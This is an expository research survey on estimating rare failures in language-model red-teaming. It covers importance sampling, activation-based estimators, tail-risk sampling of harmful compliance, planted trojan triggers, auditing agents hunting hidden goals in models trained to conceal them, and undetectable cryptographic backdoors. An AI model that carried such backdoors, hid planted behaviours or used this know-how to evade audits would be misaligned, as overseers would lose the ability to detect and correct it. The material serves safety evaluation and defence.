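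If ten kinds of failure each appear only once in half a million attacks, the chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is about one in 50,000. In fuzzing, the estimated chance of finding a new program path is also an upper bound on the chance of finding a new vulnerability, since many new paths are harmless.

A language model has no comparable code paths, so a red team has to decide what counts as a kind of failure. With seven broad kinds, each soon appears more than once and the estimate falls to zero. If every different wording counts as a new kind, the estimate stays close to the attack success rate.

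The estimate also depends on how the search draws its inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the risk from an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. An attacker who searches differently may easily find a failure that the tester's method almost never produces. Training can also make the estimate misleadingly low. As an attacker model narrows to a few patterns, fewer kinds of failure appear only once, so the estimate falls even though the target is no safer.

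### Reweighting a biased search

Importance sampling uses draws from one distribution to estimate a failure rate under another. It relies on the identity

Σ d(x) e(x) = Σ q(x) × (d(x) / q(x)) × e(x)

where e(x) is the chance that the target fails on input x. The search draws inputs from q, and each failure counts as d(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Inputs that q makes more common count for less, which corrects the bias. As with any sampling method, q must give a positive probability to every failure that is possible under d.

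Suppose a red team wants to estimate how often the toy target fails under the attacker model's prior, but draws evenly from the 100,000 combinations. A million draws hit the failure about ten times. The team weights each hit by the failure's probability under the prior divided by its probability under even sampling, which is 10⁻⁷/10⁻⁵, or 0.01. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the million draws gives the correct rate of 10⁻⁷. Sampling from the prior would take about 100 million draws to get ten hits.

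Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can supply the draws, as long as one can calculate the ratio d(x)/q(x). But the estimate can then miss the same failures as the red-teaming method.

### A small error bar on a wrong estimate

A hypothetical target has two separate groups of failures, with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ in deployment, so its true failure rate is 10⁻⁵. A search has learned to produce the rarer group half the time but the more common group only once in a billion draws. Within each group, failures appear in the same proportions as in deployment.

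In 10,000 draws, the search hits the rarer group about 5,000 times. Each hit counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁶. The standard error calculated from the sample is about 1% of the estimate, yet the estimate is ten times too low.

Importance sampling is still correct on average over many repetitions, because a few enormous overestimates balance many underestimates. There is a one in 100,000 chance that the 10,000 draws include the more common group. One hit would get a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁹, or 9,000, and would raise the estimated failure rate to about 0.9. A red team that runs the search once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

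Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, use a simple case to prove that a search can miss the more probable failures and still appear accurate. The input is a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if the number is at least γ or at most −kγ, and the search moves the centre of the curve to γ. With γ = 5 and k = 0.9, the upper region has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the lower one 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The search reaches the lower region about once in 10²¹ draws, so its estimate of the failure probability is about 13 times too low. Their theorem shows that the true relative error grows exponentially with γ, while the error calculated from the sample is almost always much smaller.

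Hitting failures often is no protection, as Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) stress in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. A driving simulation gives a striking example. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, estimated how often a car with automatic braking would crash when the car in front stopped suddenly. A crash required the obstacle detector to fail many times in a row. They compared plain sampling, a simple hand-made proposal and one that adapted over ten rounds of 100 simulations:

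| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | not given |
| Hand-made proposal | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Hand-made proposal, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The hand-made proposal crashed the car most often, but its crashes were extremely unlikely with the real detector. Running ten times as many simulations raised its estimate by a factor of about 18,000, so the first error bar was unreliable. The adaptive proposal found crashes that were much more likely, and its estimate was about 10³³ times higher.

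Nobody knows the true crash probability in this simulation, but the higher estimate is much more credible. If an estimate is never negative and is correct on average, it can be 20 or more times the true value at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be too high. The true probability is therefore probably above 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. There is no similar limit on how often an estimate can be 20 times too low, so a low estimate from importance sampling is weak evidence of safety, even though a high one is good evidence of danger.

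To avoid underestimating the probability of failure, Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that whole region. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee needs a strong assumption, roughly that increasing any of the input's numbers never turns a failure into a success. Prompts have no natural order of this kind, so the method doesn't carry over directly to red-teaming.

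### Estimating rare outputs without finding them

Wu and Hilton brought the problem of estimating very small probabilities to language models by estimating how often a given token would be a model's top prediction on random input. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion samples for each kind of input. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs of the model.

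Two of the methods used importance sampling. They followed the model's gradients towards inputs that produced the token, then corrected for the bias. These methods have to find at least one such input, so they are a form of red-teaming. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, to values that the sample didn't contain.

The better activation method splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It assumes that the parts are also independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns a sample of 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It can give a positive estimate even when no sampled input produces the token.

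In principle, estimating the probability of a failure could work even where every search for an example fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces one particular string is computationally infeasible. But the outputs behave like random strings, so one can estimate the probability of that string as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding an input that produces it.

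Importance sampling did best in the experiments, but many estimates were zero, for which the scoring rule was undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A red team testing a new model would have no known probabilities to fit the formula to.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. The input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombines activations avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens. Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting on activations instead of inputs, raising the target token's score one level at a time. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered.

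The best method depends on which errors matter more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better because its errors were usually overestimates. A red team worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer that method if it can handle the false alarms.

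Both activation methods may rely on activations that no real text would produce, because they don't have to find an input that produces them. The tests were also far simpler than red-teaming, with tiny models, independent random tokens and a single output token. The reference values were uncertain too, since at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. All these methods need a precise definition of the failure in advance, so they can't be used to find a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

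### Rare answers to a fixed question

A target can also fail rarely because its answers to the same question vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests and no special attack text. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most predictable answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Phi-4, another open-weight model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

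To avoid drawing so many answers, the researchers made an unsafe version of each target by shifting its activations in a direction associated with compliance. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and reweighted them. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

The comparison left out requests for which all 10,000 plain samples were harmless, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures, where the unsafe version might miss some way in which the real target fails. Rewording a request can also change the estimate greatly. For one request, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

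### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues estimate how risk grows as the number of queries increases. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the target gives a harmful answer to it. In most experiments, they use the target's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer, so they can measure tiny probabilities without repeated sampling.

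Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. They fit this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in a test set and extrapolated it to larger n.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the forecast shrinks it by another quarter each time the queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about three in 100,000, and one query in 100,000 should have one above about four in 10,000.

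Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

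The forecasts can also help a red team choose an attacker model. Jones and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model with spending it on fewer queries from a better one. Their method picked the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was right more often. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time.

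The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. The method also assumes that the riskiest queries in the sample resemble the still riskier ones outside it. The toy target breaks this second assumption because every combination but one has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, so a sample that misses the working combination contains no trend to extend.

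### Testing the search on planted failures

Planted failures measure blind spots more directly, because the tester knows what the search should find. The search's recall is the share of planted failures it finds.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, organisers planted triggers in open-weight Pythia language models. Each trigger was a phrase that made the model produce a particular malicious string. Contestants received the models and the strings and had to reconstruct the triggers. Recall here measured how closely their answers matched the planted phrases, with partial credit for shared words.

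*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16, comparable to submitting random sentences similar to the sample triggers. A participant's account in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best result at about 0.17 and the random baseline at 0.14. Three standard gradient-based methods scored below that baseline, between 0.105 and 0.131.

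The contestants were much better at finding other phrases that produced the same malicious strings. Such a phrase is enough for a red team that only needs to show that a model can fail, but a developer who blocks it leaves the planted trigger in place. The contestants also knew the exact output to look for, unlike a red team searching for an unknown failure.

Other methods look for traces that the planting left in the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that tries to make a model repeat memorised examples from its poisoned training data, then looks for recurring phrases and tests them as triggers. For triggers with a fixed output, the method detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The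 method may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if training has taught the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial success of this kind. In one test, a model repeated a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them triggered the behaviour. In another test, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested playing an archaic character. A search based only on the target's answers would have discarded these prompts as failures, so the model's internals can provide intermediate steps that its outputs don't show.

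### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Newer tests plant a general tendency instead of a fixed trigger. In the post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent tried to discover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret, a challenge previously given to human research teams. The agent succeeded 42% of the time. A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

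In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

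The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a separate model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text without the usual chat format. When the agent had to write such openings itself, the tool brought no improvement. The improvement therefore came from having another model write varied inputs, although it was concentrated in models trained on documents.

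Average success rates hid large differences between behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had collected using its 106 standard instructions. This lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, but the agent recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with ordinary chat. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard instructions focus mainly on opportunities for serious sabotage, so they make some behaviours easier to notice but help little with others.

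### Were the planted failures improbable?

None of these tests reports how likely the search was to propose an input that revealed the planted failure. In *AuditBench*, the probability must often have been high, because some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. An agent that misses such a behaviour has probably seen it without recognising it. Behaviours that depend on a topic, such as loyalty to a country, are harder to reach, but an agent working through a list of political topics would soon reach them.

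The trojan competition is closer to the opposite extreme. Even if each token had a probability of one in a hundred, a ten-token trigger would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so one would expect low recall from a search that gets no useful feedback.

The range between these extremes matters most for guided search, because feedback might determine whether the search finds a failure there. A better test would plant failures with known prior probabilities under the attacker model, such as one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. One way to do this, suggested by the toy target, is to make each trigger a combination of a language, a format and a topic. The tester could measure how often the attacker model chooses each feature, check whether the choices are independent, and calculate the probability of each combination. Comparing recall at each probability level with the recall expected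 from plain sampling would show how much the guidance helps.

Such a test would need many planted failures. If a search found all 20 failures at one level, its true recall for failures of that kind could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The result would apply to natural failures only if they resembled the planted ones. A fault added by brief extra training may be easier to detect than one that developed over months of ordinary training, or it may have a much narrower trigger.

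### Faults that no efficient search can find

Some planted faults would stay hidden however much the search improved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to use a digital signature scheme to add such a fault to any machine learning model. In these schemes, a secret key is used to sign messages and a public key to check signatures. The altered model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model gives the answer the planter wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

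Anyone with the secret key can trigger the fault at will. Anyone without it who can only query the model would have to forge a signature, and under the proof's assumptions, no efficient method can do this. As with the exact password described earlier, a near miss looks the same as a random string, so feedback can't guide a search towards a valid signature.

The paper also proves a stronger result for certain simple types of model. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a fault that even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot detect. This result also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

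Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a more common way of planting faults can't achieve this kind of secrecy. The theorem covers attacks in which the planter influences training only through labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If those examples teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the planter's training fails as well.

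Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern. The planter's and the defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which a red team may never have. Kaneko notes that having the model's weights doesn't by itself provide them. The planter can also make triggers rare or hard to recognise. The result is therefore most useful after an incident or a lucky discovery has supplied some examples. A red team can then learn the general rule instead of blocking triggers one at a time, but it still needs another way to find the first examples.
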